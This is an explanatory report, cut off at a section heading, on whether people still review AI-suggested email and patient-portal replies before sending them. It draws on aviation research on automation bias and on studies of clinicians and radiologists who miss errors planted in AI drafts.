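# Automation bias in one-click replies: whether people stop reviewing what they send

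## What a one-click reply is and what reviewing it means

A suggested reply is a response that software writes for someone who has received a message. It may be three words or several paragraphs long. It is a one-click reply if a single tap or click is enough to accept or send it. Google had added such replies to one of its email apps by 2016. Email programs now write whole messages in the user's own style and fill in flight times and booking codes. In most of these products, a person still presses the button, and the recipient has little reason to suspect that software wrote the message.

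Whether that person keeps reading what they send is less certain. Reviewing a suggestion means reading it closely enough to notice a mistake before sending it. Psychologists who studied pilots found that people often follow a generally helpful machine when they would otherwise have checked for themselves, and named this tendency automation bias. In email, though, the stakes are usually lower, and the sender often knows the right answer before the draft appears. We can use the pilot research to decide what to look for in email, but not to estimate how often automation bias happens there.

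### From incoming message to suggestion

The products share a basic sequence. The software processes an incoming message, generates candidate answers and shows one or more of them. The user then ignores them, edits one, or sends one as it stands. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) describe this sequence in *Smart Reply*, a paper on the Google system of that name, which ran in an app called Inbox by Gmail. They had looked at several million pairs of emails and replies and found that about a quarter of the replies had 20 tokens or fewer (a token is roughly a word or a punctuation mark), so short replies seemed worth offering ready-made.

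A small neural network went first. It estimated how likely the recipient was to answer the message from a phone, using the words of the message and signs of acquaintance, such as whether the sender was in the recipient's address book. If the estimate fell below a threshold, nothing appeared. This kept suggestions away from newsletters and from messages that raised open-ended questions or sensitive topics, and in the end about 11 percent of messages got them. For those messages a larger network scored possible answers and searched for the most probable one:

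$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R} P(r \mid o)$$

Here *o* is the original message, *r* is a possible reply, and *R* is the set of all replies the system could offer. Google's engineers built *R* from the few million most frequent sentences in users' anonymised mail. They grouped the sentences by meaning and had human raters check the groups. They needed this precaution because a common reply can still be a bad one to suggest to a stranger, and they gave "thanks hon!" and "yup, got it thx" as examples.

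The last stage picked three answers with different meanings. Because the network strongly favored "yes", the designers added a rule that put a refusal in third place if the top two answers included an affirmative one and the top three included no refusal. For the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" the user saw two ways to accept and one to decline. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) still describes the same trigger, followed by a search for about a hundred high-scoring candidates, which were typically cut to three.

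The formula has no term for whether the reply is true. Kannan and colleagues give the example of a message proposing a meeting on Tuesday or Wednesday, for which the network produced both "I can do Tuesday" and "I can do Wednesday". The network predicted what people tend to write back without access to a calendar, so only the user could tell which suggestion, if any, was right. Choosing among three suggestions did at least require some reading. Of the suggestions people used, 45 percent came from the first position, 35 percent from the second and 20 percent from the third, so people who used a suggestion passed over the first one more than half the time.

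### From short phrases to finished drafts

In January 2026, Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* introduced Suggested Replies, the successor to Smart Reply. Google described them as "one-click responses" that use the context of the conversation and match how the user writes. Thubron's *Google is putting even more AI into Gmail* describes them as longer and more detailed than the short canned phrases they replaced. According to Google's help page, the software also takes details such as flight times, soccer schedules and hotel booking codes from the earlier mail of users on eligible paid plans. Google also warns there that these features may suggest inaccurate or inappropriate information.

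Help me write, a related Gmail feature, starts from an instruction that the user types, so it is more a drafting tool than a suggested reply, but it raises the same problem for the reader. Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026) announced in May that the feature can automatically insert information from the user's Gmail and Google Drive into a draft. In November, Google began extending the feature to many more people with work and school accounts, according to Sood's *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users* (2026).

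The length of a suggestion changes the person's role. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) distinguishes tools that complete a sentence while someone is writing from tools that replace the writing. It also reports an earlier experiment by Fu and colleagues that compared the two. People who received suggestions for whole emails acted as editors and finished faster. Those who received single-sentence suggestions felt a greater sense of agency and wrote more original content. If that holds outside the laboratory, a person who accepts whole drafts contributes mostly by checking them, and contributes little if they stop checking.

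Superhuman, a paid email program, identifies which incoming emails need an answer and drafts one as soon as each arrives, before the user has opened anything, according to the company's *Auto Reminders & Auto Drafts*. In *Introducing*, the company's announcement of Auto Drafts 2.0, Vohra adds that the drafts can use other emails, the calendar and web research. Vohra's *New in Superhuman Mail*, written at an earlier stage of the product, described users editing the drafts before sending them and promised that "soon, you wouldn't need to edit at all".

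The latest step was to let an assistant send the email itself. In July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude could search and read a user's email but still could not create, send or change a message, according to Anthropic's product documentation page *Gmail*. By 19 August it could. TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* collected the first reactions, including one user's fear that Claude would reveal their costs, or another client's intellectual property, to a client.

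### What each product requires before a message goes out

Gmail's "one-click" responses take two taps once the email is open, according to Google's instructions for Android. The user taps a suggestion and then taps Send. Between the taps, the draft is on the screen and the user can edit it. The user can also select "Sources" above a suggestion to find the emails that the software drew on.

Superhuman's drafts need only one click. Where the software cannot infer something, such as a date or a name, it leaves a placeholder, and an alert appears if the user hits send with the placeholder still there. The alert does not catch a date that the software filled in wrongly. The program also revisits each draft once a day and updates it if something has changed, until the user edits it. A person who reads a draft on Monday without editing it and sends it on Wednesday may therefore be sending text they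 have not read. Superhuman advertises the option of sending fully written emails on the user's behalf as well, "if you want".

Press reports and documentation give different impressions of whether Claude asks for approval before sending email. 9to5Google's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* warned that a reply could go out "sight-unseen" once the user had asked for one. In late October 2026, Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* said that Claude asked for approval before each send, reply or forward by default, though account owners on Team and Enterprise plans could let members turn the requests off. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* explained the permissions for each tool and suggested a looser setting for anyone annoyed by the "constant requests for permission". By 27 November, Anthropic had added an exception to the default. In Auto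 mode, Claude can send without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic states that the check can miss risky actions.

Claude in Auto mode is therefore a case of automatic sending, in which software sends messages without the user approving each one. The user asked for a reply but did not approve its wording. In the other arrangements the user does approve the wording, but the software records that approval only as a tap. As the makers describe these steps, the send button works whether or not the user has read the draft.

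### What there is to check

In 2016, users could review a suggested reply at a glance. Google had vetted the phrases in advance, and its engineers had replaced personal names, web addresses and phone numbers with neutral symbols before training, so a suggestion contained almost nothing specific that could be false. The user only needed to know whether "Sure, I'll be there" was what they meant. Reviewing a 2026 draft takes more work, and different parts of the review require different kinds of knowledge.

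Facts take the most work to check. Reading a draft carefully won't reveal that its hotel booking code is from last year's trip. The sender has to remember the right code or go back to the email it came from.

Commitments are easier to judge, because senders usually know what they are willing to do. They are also easy to miss, because a polite closing sentence can include a promise to send the figures by Friday. Software with access to a calendar can determine that Thursday afternoon is empty, but not whether the sender was keeping it empty on purpose.

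To review the tone, the sender has to think of the particular reader. The early engineers worried that replies would sound too familiar to a stranger. A program that imitates the user's style from past mail runs a related risk, because most people don't write to their landlord as they write to their sister. Superhuman says that its drafts adapt to each correspondent, and the sender can judge how well a draft does this before the recipient does.

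Reviewing a reply also includes checking that the address is right and that the recipient should see what the draft contains. The user who feared for another client's intellectual property was worried about a draft that might be entirely accurate but could do harm if sent to the wrong person. This is a greater concern when a program draws on the whole mailbox than it was when suggestions came from a fixed list.

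Omissions may be the hardest problems to notice, because nothing on the screen draws attention to them. For example, a draft might answer only two of the three questions in the incoming message, or leave out a warning the sender would have included if they had written the reply themselves. To notice the omission, the sender has to go back to the incoming message or think about the situation apart from the draft, and they can read every word of the draft without doing either.

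### Terms from the cockpit

The vocabulary for these failures comes largely from aviation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpits", in which computer displays have replaced dials. They used the term "automation bias" for errors people make when they treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The pilot follows the automated cue instead of finding and weighing the information themselves. In email, a sender who would normally check the calendar before answering accepts "Tuesday works for me" because it is already in the draft.

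In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments, Skitka divides the errors that result from automation bias into two kinds. Errors of commission happen when people follow an automated instruction without verifying it, or despite contrary evidence from other sources. For example, a client asks when a contract ends, and the sender taps Send on a draft that gives 30 June when the attached contract gives 30 July. Errors of omission happen when people fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. For example, a neighbour offers to feed the cat, and the draft thanks her and confirms the dates but doesn't mention the cat's medicine. The sender would have remembered the medicine if writing from scratch, but sends the draft without adding it.

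The second term fits email a little loosely. A cockpit aid monitors the instruments and alerts the crew, so its silence implies that all is well, while an omission from a draft implies no such thing. But in both cases the person thinks only about what the machine's output brings up.

Complacency, a related idea also from aviation, means checking an automated system less than its actual error rate warrants, typically after it has proved reliable. In aviation, the word described crews and controllers who failed to check a system because they assumed it was working. Suppose one draft in fifty contains a wrong detail, and after some months of good drafts a sender reads only the first line of each before sending it. This is complacency if the wrong details matter, but skimming may be sensible if the drafts only ever say "thanks, got it". Identifying complacency therefore requires a judgement about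 how much checking would be enough, as well as evidence of how much the sender does.

Automation bias and complacency overlap, and some researchers have proposed treating them as one. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, in effect does this by defining automation bias as a tendency "to overly rely on AI systems". For email, the two seem worth keeping apart. Automation bias concerns what a person relies on when they decide, and complacency concerns how much they check, so a sender could show automation bias on the first day of use, before the tool had built up any record of reliability.

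### Four measures of review

Researchers and companies can't see from a log of sent mail whether people reviewed their replies, so they use indirect measures, some of which track review more closely than others.

The acceptance rate is the share of suggestions shown that users take up. It measures whether people find the suggestions useful, and it depends on what is counted. Kannan and colleagues report that Smart Reply assisted with 10 percent of mobile replies, but this is a share of replies rather than of suggestions shown, so it isn't an acceptance rate. BGR's *Google Unveils Ambitious Gmail Overhaul, And It's All About AI* gives Google's figure that 70 percent of Help me write's enterprise users choose its suggestions. That counts people, so someone who accepts one suggestion in twenty may count the same as someone who accepts them all. Neither figure measures whether users read the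 text.

The unedited share is the percentage of accepted suggestions that people send without any change. Companies can compute it easily, and Vohra's statement that 60 percent of Superhuman's Auto Drafts go out unedited is one example. But it can mislead as a measure of review. In an invented example, Ana and Ben each accept 100 drafts, and five in each set contain a wrong date. Ana reads everything, corrects the five dates and sends the other 95 drafts unchanged. Ben reads only the greetings, changes "Dear" to "Hi" in 40 drafts, and sends all five wrong dates. Ana's unedited share is 95 percent and Ben's is 60 percent, which makes Ben look more careful than Ana.

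Reading time, the interval between a draft appearing on the screen and the sender tapping Send, can show that a message was not fully read, but not that it was. Most people take about half a minute to read a hundred words, so a message of that length sent after three seconds was not read in full. A two-minute interval is much harder to interpret, because the sender may have been checking a booking code or doing something unrelated.

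The catch rate is the share of faulty suggestions that the user corrects before sending. In the example, Ana's is 100 percent and Ben's is zero. It is the only one of the four measures that tests review directly, but it is also the hardest to obtain, because someone has to know which suggestions were faulty. An office worker who receives ten drafts a day, with two in every hundred faulty, sees about one faulty draft in a working week. Researchers therefore tend to plant the faults themselves.

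Skitka's first experiment shows how this works, though it used a simulated flight task rather than email. Eighty students each faced 100 events requiring a response, and half the students had an automated aid that prompted them. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and for six others it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the instruments never were. On average, they missed 2.44 of the six unprompted events, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, so they caught about a third at best.

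The result on missed events is convincing because students without the aid noticed nearly all six, so the events were not too hard to see. An email study needs a similar comparison group, because a sender who could not have known that a booking code was wrong may score zero even after reading the draft carefully. It also needs a rule for scoring users who discard a faulty draft and write their own reply, since they avoid the mistake without showing that they noticed it. Even a low catch rate would not show whether people would do better alone. In Skitka's study, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

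## How often suggestions are sent unchanged

People who have stopped reading drafts will send most of them unchanged, so the share sent unchanged is a reasonable first measure of whether people review what they send. It is an imperfect measure because careful readers also leave good drafts as they are. Published figures range from under 3 percent to 60 percent, partly because some are shares of all the drafts the software wrote and others are shares of only the drafts people used. The rest of the gap seems to come from differences in the drafts and in how free people were to ignore them.

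### An experiment with constituents' letters

The most detailed figures on whole drafts come from a simulated office in *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 120 people through the paid-study website Prolific to act as staff for a legislator. Each person answered three real open letters to American politicians, averaging 97 words, on subjects such as health insurance and climate change. The researchers left out openly polarizing topics. Forty people wrote without help, forty could type "@" to choose among five suggested sentences as often as they liked, and forty could click "Generate" to load a complete reply into the editor. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, generated the suggestions.

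Everyone in the whole-draft group asked for at least one draft. They sent 31 of 120 replies (25.8 percent) without edits, and someone deleted the draft and wrote their own reply only twice. On average, 75.75 percent of the tokens in the final replies came from the draft. *Content-Driven Local Response* describes a later mobile prototype in which people composed 30 percent of emails wholly from suggestions.

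People who got single sentences were more selective than those who got whole drafts. They requested between six and seven suggestions per letter, accepted about half, and wrote about half the tokens in their replies themselves. They accepted 60.5 percent of the suggestions that answered a sentence they had highlighted in the letter, but only 36.7 percent of those that continued their own text. They had to decide on each suggestion separately, whereas someone with a whole draft could make one decision about the entire reply.

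People given whole drafts finished all three letters in 8.53 minutes on average, against 16.40 minutes for people without help and 15.77 for those given suggested sentences. Just under three minutes per letter is enough to read both the letter and the draft, which together ran to about 170 words and would take most people less than a minute to read. But this is a group average, and the replies that people sent unchanged were presumably the quickest. Some of those could have gone out unread without affecting the average much.

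The 31 replies are also hard to interpret because each person wrote three. They might have come from as few as 11 people, nearly all of whom edited nothing, which would suggest a habit. They might also have come from 31 people who each found one draft good enough, which would suggest they were judging individual drafts.

Participants weren't working for a real legislator, so they had no record of the office's positions or promises to check the draft against. They also earned a flat $5 regardless of how long they took, which rewarded sending the first acceptable text. Office staff might be more careful because they may have to answer for a letter later, or less careful after handling hundreds of letters. Participants handled only three, too few to measure whether care declines with volume.

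Recipients might not have minded the unedited drafts. Fu and colleagues asked 1,000 other people whether the replies were helpful and reasonable, and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. Drafts straight from GPT-3 scored 0.62, slightly above the 0.57 for replies that people wrote without help, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Replies written with the help of whole drafts scored 0.69. A participant who read a draft, liked it and sent it was therefore judging it much as these readers did. One participant described the suggested email as "similar to what I would've written anyways". However, the readers could not tell whether a reply promised something the office wouldn't do.

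### Figures from the companies

Superhuman's 60 percent is more than twice as high, but it is the company's claim about its own product. Vohra doesn't specify what it is 60 percent of, but gives it alongside the claim that users send 40 percent of Auto Drafts within a day. AI Central's *The Agentic Mailroom*, a newsletter commentary that draws on testing by the technology news site TechCrunch, takes the 60 percent as a share of the drafts that users sent within a day during the beta period. On that reading, users sent about 24 percent of all drafts unedited within a day (0.40 × 0.60).

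If the 60 percent were instead a share of all drafts, users would have to send at least another 20 percent of drafts after the first day, which is possible but seems odd for email replies. Vohra's announcement doesn't include the number of users or an error rate, so even under the likelier interpretation, readers can't tell how many of the unedited drafts contained mistakes.

According to AI Central, the drafts that TechCrunch tested confirmed with publicists when a journalist could publish a story, proposed meeting times from the user's calendar and redirected requests that were someone else's job. One draft agreed to a meeting after midnight. After a correction, drafts began to decline such times.

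AI Central concludes from the 60 percent unedited share that most professional email is routine enough for software to write. That would follow only if users had read the drafts and found nothing to change, and the share doesn't show whether they did. The conclusion also generalizes from drafts that users sent within a day, which were a minority of all drafts and probably the easier ones.

Vohra also claims that each draft saves 9 minutes. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, people without help took about five and a half minutes per letter, including reading time. The 9-minute figure is hard to accept for ordinary replies unless it includes time spent searching for things like booking details. One early user praised the drafts for finding these.

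Google's 70 percent figure for Help me write is even less informative about editing, because it counts people rather than drafts. Munis (2026), in *Google takes first steps toward an AI product that can actually tackle*, reports that the figure covers Google Docs as well as Gmail. Someone who inserted a draft counts as having taken the suggestion even if they rewrote every line or never sent the result to anyone.

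### Replies to patients

Hospitals have better records of what people do with suggested replies. Several American health systems now use AI to draft replies to patients' messages inside their medical record software, which logs what staff click. The stakes are higher than in most email. Epic supplied the system in every live deployment described here whose supplier is known. Its screen shows the clinician the draft with the patient's message, and the clinician must click either "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". The usual measure of use is how often clinicians choose "Start with Draft".

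In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 staff at a large New York health system used only 19.4 percent of AI-drafted replies between October 2023 and August 2024. The software drafted an answer to every message, including the 80 percent that got no reply. If the 19.4 percent is a share of the messages that staff answered, they used only about 4 percent of all drafts. Replies went out 6.76 percent sooner with the drafts, although staff took slightly more steps in the inbox.

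Other deployments had similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies, seven of them in working record systems. Three of those seven reported rates of use: 12 percent (English and colleagues, 21,323 drafts), 17.5 percent (Afshar and colleagues) and 20 percent (Garcia and colleagues).

Use varied widely around the 20 percent average. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia and colleagues report that primary care nurses used 11 percent of the drafts available to them and clinical pharmacists used 44 percent. The average also gives each clinician's rate equal weight, whether they answered five messages or five hundred. Clinicians had an average of about 59 drafts available and used about 9, so the share of all available drafts that were used was closer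 to 14 percent.

Clinicians who start with a draft don't necessarily send it unchanged. Afshar and colleagues also measured how much the final replies differed from the drafts, and Hu and colleagues report that clinicians used only 2.6 percent of drafts with minimal edits or none. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "near-universal need" in real-world pilots for clinicians to edit the drafts before sending them.

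Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, measured time spent on messages instead. At UC San Diego Health, 52 physicians volunteered to receive drafts. The researchers randomly assigned 25 to start immediately and 27 to start three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who had not volunteered. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts was associated with a 21.8 percent increase in reading time and a 17.9 percent increase in reply length. The time physicians spent writing replies did not change significantly.

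Reading time ran from when a physician selected a message until they clicked to begin a reply, so it could include reading the draft as well as the patient's message. It would be expected to rise if physicians looked at drafts before deciding whether to use them. But the estimated rise is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.2 to 41.0 percent. The median for the group that started later had also risen from 25 to 29 seconds before they had any drafts, compared with a rise of one second among physicians who never had them. Anything a physician read after clicking "Start with Draft" counted as reply time, so time spent checking the draft can't be separated from time spent typing.

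In the paper's examples, physicians did review the drafts. One patient wrote about elbow pain, and the draft suggested considering an X-ray or a physical therapy referral. The physician kept only the draft's opening sentence, answering that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an acute injury and asking the patient to come in for an examination first. In another case, the draft offered to write a new prescription at a higher dose. The physician asked about the risk of side effects instead, but kept the good wishes for a trip to Thailand. Tai-Seale and colleagues selected these cases, so the examples can't show how common such corrections were.

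Patients would have had trouble telling whether a physician had edited a reply, because by default replies carried a line stating that the physician had "reviewed and edited" the message. In the elbow example, this line was already in the draft, with a name filled in, before the physician had made any changes.

### Notes of medical visits

Some software listens to a medical appointment and drafts the visit note for the patient's record. Doctors approve these notes in a similar way to AI-drafted replies, and hospitals have measured the editing of notes more closely. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) studied 31 volunteer physicians at UC Davis Health who produced 7,545 AI-drafted notes in July and August 2024. Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply editing data for only 960 notes. Physicians left 143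 of those (14.9 percent) unedited, and in the median note they changed 9 percent of the words.

The physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors and had no concerns about 68 percent of them. By that standard, a physician who read every draft could have left far more than 14.9 percent unedited, so the low figure isn't evidence that people had stopped reading, though it doesn't show that they were reading either. About 5.3 percent of the rated drafts had an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. If physicians had left notes unedited without regard to their content, seven or eight of the 143 unedited notes would have contained such an error.

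The amount of editing is not a reliable measure of whether anyone caught these errors. One draft attributed a spouse's anxiety medication to the patient, which takes only a few words to fix. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4 percent of the words, the most of any specialty, although they gave perfect scores to all 26 of the drafts they rated. The two sets of notes are small and may not overlap, but these doctors seem to have been rewriting mostly to suit their own style.

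### Why the figures differ

Differences in stakes could explain why clinicians send few drafts unchanged and Superhuman's users send many. A wrong dose can hurt someone in a way that a bland letter to an imaginary constituent can't. But stakes don't explain why people with the same tool and similar responsibilities differ. At UC Davis, one physician changed an average of 1.9 percent of the words in a note and another changed 69.3 percent. Either the drafts suited some physicians much better than others, or some physicians were much more willing to accept them with few changes.

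The quality of the drafts also affects how often clinicians use them, though not always. Hu and colleagues report that invented facts and a poor grasp of context are common problems in drafts to patients, and in one simulated oncology study about 7 percent of drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Better instructions to the software raised use of the drafts from 12 to 20 percent in New York. In Afshar and colleagues' deployment, however, new instructions reduced thumbs-down ratings but did not change how often clinicians used the drafts.

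Better models may have raised Superhuman's figures. Vohra admitted, according to AI Central, that an earlier version of the company's automatic drafts, which used GPT-3.5, sounded like an overly enthusiastic AI salesperson. The hospital deployments in Hu and colleagues' review used GPT-4, now an old model, so their low figures may not hold for current drafts. But participants in Fu and colleagues' study used the even older GPT-3 and sent a quarter of their replies unchanged. Their task was easier for the software, since a sympathetic letter about climate change requires no knowledge of the recipient's medical history.

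Long drafts take longer to check, and busy people may prefer to write two lines themselves. In Hu and colleagues' review, every study that compared lengths found AI replies considerably longer than human ones. Physicians in New York favored the shorter drafts.

The length of a draft also affects what people send. In San Diego, replies grew longer once physicians had access to drafts. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the drafts were short, about 74 words, and people who used them sent replies averaging 88 words, compared with 116 for people writing alone. The researchers suggest that participants anchored on the draft's length and were less likely to add anything. The share of drafts sent unedited doesn't measure this effect, because a sender can edit several sentences of a draft and still leave out a paragraph they would have written without it.

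Selection probably explains more of the gap than any of these. Fu and colleagues' participants had to click to get a draft, so they had already decided they wanted one. Hospital drafts appeared whether or not anyone had asked, and clinicians ignored about four in five. If Afshar and colleagues' 2.6 percent and 17.5 percent are both shares of all drafts, then clinicians made few or no changes to about 15 percent of the drafts they used. That is much closer to Fu and colleagues' 26 percent than 2.6 percent is.

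People who reject most drafts may have good reason to accept the rest. A clinician who passes over the long, vague or mistaken drafts is left with those that need little work, so sending some of them unchanged doesn't show carelessness. Hu and colleagues describe a small study of 42 messages in which clinicians' decisions to use a draft correlated strongly with automated measures of its quality. This suggests that they chose drafts at least partly on merit.

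Rejecting a draft can take much less attention than approving one. Clinicians can see at a glance that a reply is too long or has the wrong tone, and some may click "Start Blank Reply" out of habit without looking at the draft at all. A short, well-phrased draft may still give the wrong dose. One group of researchers deliberately put such errors in drafts to see how many of them physicians would correct.

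## Whether senders catch mistakes in the drafts they approve

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) reports what seems to be the closest thing yet to a direct test of whether people catch mistakes in suggested replies. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area handled 18 patient messages in a simulation. Every message came with an AI draft that the physician could edit before "sending" it, and four of the drafts were faulty.

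Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes four faulty drafts. One misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in a reply about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can be fatal without treatment.

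In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6 percent of the four faulty drafts. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of them, and only one physician corrected all four.

Even so, 90 percent of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy, 70 percent called them accurate, and 75 percent (15 physicians) called them safe to use. Only one physician had caught every fault, so at least 14 of those 15 had just sent a faulty reply. Their opinion had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts were sound, but using the drafts had evidently not taught them where the drafts went wrong.

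The faults called for different checks. Anyone who read the draft closely could see the misspelled drug name. A physician had to know the current guidance to spot the outdated vaccine advice. The drafts about the blood clot and the ketoacidosis could look fine until the physician went back to the patient's message and worked out what was wrong with the patient.

A typo should have been much easier to catch than a missed diagnosis, yet the miss rates were similar. Fifteen physicians missed the ketoacidosis, and based on the overall average, close to 13 missed each of the other errors. Perhaps some physicians saw the typo but left it because the patient would know which medicine they meant, in which case they would still count as having missed it.

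### Edited but still wrong

Between 35 and 45 percent of the physicians, or seven to nine people, sent each faulty draft without any edits, Medical Economics reports. At least 13 sent each draft with the mistake still in it, so at least four had edited the draft without correcting the mistake.

The same figures give a rough catch rate for physicians who edited the drafts. Between 11 and 13 physicians edited each faulty draft, and at most seven removed the fault, so more than a third of those who edited it left the fault in place.

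Some of the physicians may have edited like Ben, the invented sender who changed "Dear" to "Hi" and sent the wrong dates. They may have only warmed up the tone or cut a paragraph. Others may have sensed a problem and only half fixed it, such as by adding "call us if it gets worse" to the advice about stomach viruses. In either case, a hospital that counted edited drafts as reviewed would count some failed reviews as successful.

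A physician who didn't know that the vaccination guidance had changed could also read the whole draft, agree with it and send it unedited. Biro and colleagues measured whether the fault remained in the reply, which is what matters to the patient. But a fault can remain because the physician didn't read the draft, read it without noticing the fault, or noticed the fault and didn't mind.

### What people miss without AI

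All 20 physicians had drafts, so the experiment can't show how many of the misses the drafts caused. A physician writing without a draft might also have mistaken the ketoacidosis for a stomach bug, or given last year's vaccine advice from memory. Skitka's flight experiment avoided this problem by having half the students work without the aid.

People also miss many errors when they check text written without AI. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a paper on errors in spreadsheets, collects detection rates from studies in which people looked at every word, statement or formula. Proofreaders found 85 to 95 percent of misspellings that don't form a word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70 percent of those that do, such as "love" for "live". Software inspectors working alone found 40 to 60 percent of errors, and people checking spreadsheets found 50 to 60 percent of the errors that researchers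 had planted.

People can evidently read everything and still miss nearly half of the errors. Biro's physicians did worse, catching about a third, but the comparison is loose because inspectors and proofreaders look for errors, while the physicians were trying to answer patients. Two of the four errors in their drafts also took a diagnosis to spot. The misspelled drug name is the closest match to proofreading, and the physicians caught it far less often than proofreaders catch errors. That suggests many of them weren't reading letter by letter, which is unsurprising for people working through an inbox.

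The sample was also small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss a fault, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 43 to 82 percent. A simulation also can't reproduce what physicians know about their own patients. At work, a physician may remember that the child has diabetes, or may look it up in the record. They may also be tired and have 60 other messages waiting. It isn't clear which of these differences would matter more.

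### When the reply becomes the software's answer

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2024) compared assisted replies with replies that physicians wrote alone. The experiment used 100 invented cases of cancer patients, each with a question about a symptom. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages in their own words, then edited drafts by GPT-4 until the drafts were fit to send.

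The physicians judged that the drafts posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings (7.1 percent) and a risk of death in one (0.6 percent). Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or failed to convey it. The ratings cover what could have happened if the drafts had been sent unedited, so they don't measure how much harm got past the physicians.

The researchers sorted the content of every reply into ten categories, such as education about the condition or an instruction to come in urgently. The content of the edited replies did not differ significantly from that of GPT-4's drafts, but it differed clearly from that of the replies physicians had written alone. The edited replies were also nearly as long as the drafts, averaging 160 words against 169, while replies written alone averaged 34.

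The physicians also agreed with each other more when they used drafts. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when two people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. For the content of replies, kappa averaged 0.10 when the physicians wrote alone and 0.52 when they used drafts. The researchers suspect that physicians adopted GPT-4's assessment. If they had used it only to phrase their own conclusions better, their replies should have differed about as much as before.

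The drafts could be an improvement on a 34-word reply, which leaves out a lot, because they gave patients more education and more advice on what to do if things changed. The instructions also asked the physicians to make each draft acceptable, which is a lower standard than making it say what they would have said, so a physician who left a good paragraph alone was following the instructions.

The drafts were less likely than the physicians' own replies to tell patients to come in for an examination, or to say what the clinician would do next. Since the edited replies had much the same mix of content as the drafts, they probably left out some of this information too. A physician could have read a draft carefully, found nothing false in it, and sent it without noticing that it left out something they would have written themselves.

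### Wrong suggestions and expert readers

Studies of medical scans show more clearly how a wrong suggestion affects an expert, although reading an X-ray has little in common with answering email. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

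RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for mammograms 79.7 percent of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent of the time when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81.3 to 24.8 percent. Even the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent, though there were only five of them.

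These falls are larger than the harm the wrong suggestions did, because the experiment compared wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with unaided reading, and correct suggestions presumably helped some radiologists reach answers they would not have reached alone. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that the researchers made up the suggestions, that the error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings.

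A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did compare readers' work with and without AI. Nine readers looked at 20 scans twice, once alone and once with AI that marked suspected aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel). On scans where the AI's marks were false, inexperienced readers gave 19 of 30 ratings of "unremarkable" when they worked alone, but only 7 of 30 when they saw the marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers gave 19 both times.

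False marks misled people who would otherwise have been right, though long experience seems to have protected against them in this study. Experience gave only partial protection in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, but both studies had so few experienced readers that the difference may be due to chance.

Training doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. The researchers put serious errors into the advice on three cases for one randomly chosen group. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered advice, although everyone had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

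Sánchez also cites an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Part of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a more general tendency to rely on an answer someone has already supplied, in which case a manager signing letters drafted by a human assistant would be prone to it too.

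The mechanism probably carries over to email, but not the percentages. The radiologists rated each mammogram themselves, and most still followed the wrong suggestion. A sender who reads a draft before deciding what to say is in a similar position. However, senders know their own plans and promises, which should help them catch false statements about their own affairs, as long as they read them. This knowledge helps less with omissions.

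### Why missing content is harder to notice

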